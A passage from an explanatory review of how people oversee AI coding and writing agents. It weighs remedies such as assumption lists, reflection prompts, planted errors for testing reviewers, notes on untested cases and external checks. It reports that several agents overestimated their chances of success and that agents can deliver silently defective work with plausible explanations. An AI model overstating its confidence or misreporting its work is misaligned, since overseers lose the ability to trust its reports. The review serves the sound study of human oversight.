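Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent needs the user to follow and authorise a series of actions as they happen. They also doubt that people will have enough time to adapt before agents change again. These arguments explain why adapting might be harder, but don't show that people can't do it.

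### When people pay attention

People check some of an agent's work more closely than the rest. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. A participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to need much effort, so people might catch more defects in work they care about.

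Checking an agent's work more carefully when the stakes are higher is sensible, but the user has to judge the stakes correctly. A prototype may later become part of a real product, along with any defects nobody looked for.

Visible failures may also make people look harder. In the coding experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second group had only six people, and the overall success rate was about the same before and after a visible failure. The result is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that one success is enough to restore a user's trust.

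### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Listing the agent's assumptions seems to help some people. In the display studies, participants liked the lists and a few used them to find errors. But people using the final display, which included such a list, still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, and automatically generated lists would probably leave out some assumptions.

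Another approach is to make users think before they accept the work. In earlier research, Buçinca and colleagues found that such prompts made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, although people liked the most effective ones least.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained an error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, a second had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed, a third had to do both, and a fourth got no prompt.

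The raw results favoured the assumptions prompt. People who had it were significantly more accurate than those who had the "what if" prompt, but not significantly more accurate than those with no prompt. But in the paper's regression, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgment with the assumptions prompt were 0.45 times the odds with no prompt.

The regression ranks all four groups in the reverse order of the raw results. It also finds that people did better on the tasks with errors, while the raw results show they did worse. One analysis may have swapped correct and incorrect answers, but the paper doesn't discuss this. Until someone explains the conflict, the experiment is poor evidence for or against the prompt.

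Visible failures get people's attention, so an organisation could create some on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake threats to X-rays of real bags. A reviewer who misses a planted error may need a break or more training. The method also gives reviewers the feedback they usually lack. But someone has to make sure the planted errors never reach the finished work, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for surveillance. They also recommend rest breaks and regular practice without AI. These are sensible precautions against fatigue and loss of skill, but none of the experiments here tested them.

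A simpler signal is a note of what the checks didn't cover. The billing program could have shown "no test includes a refund" next to "all checks passed". Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this kind of support but haven't tested it. It would address the most common problem in their experiment, which was people checking without knowing what to check.

Warnings to users shouldn't depend on the agent's own confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models, since superseded, estimated their chances of success at coding tasks. All three overestimated, and their actual success rates ranged from 22% to 35%. An interface that warned users only when the agent had doubts would therefore have given no warning of many failures.

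The case is strongest for using information from outside the agent, because it can expose errors the agent doesn't know about. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes an example from a real laboratory, where the agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. In three experiments, the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These small shares don't show how many errors the human would have missed alone, because the agents were catching errors too.

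A user can combine several of these remedies with very little effort. Before reading the agent's report on the invoice bug, the user could write down the total an old program should receive for one real invoice, then run the finished code on that invoice. If the two totals differ, the user will see the mistake even if the agent's explanation sounds reasonable.
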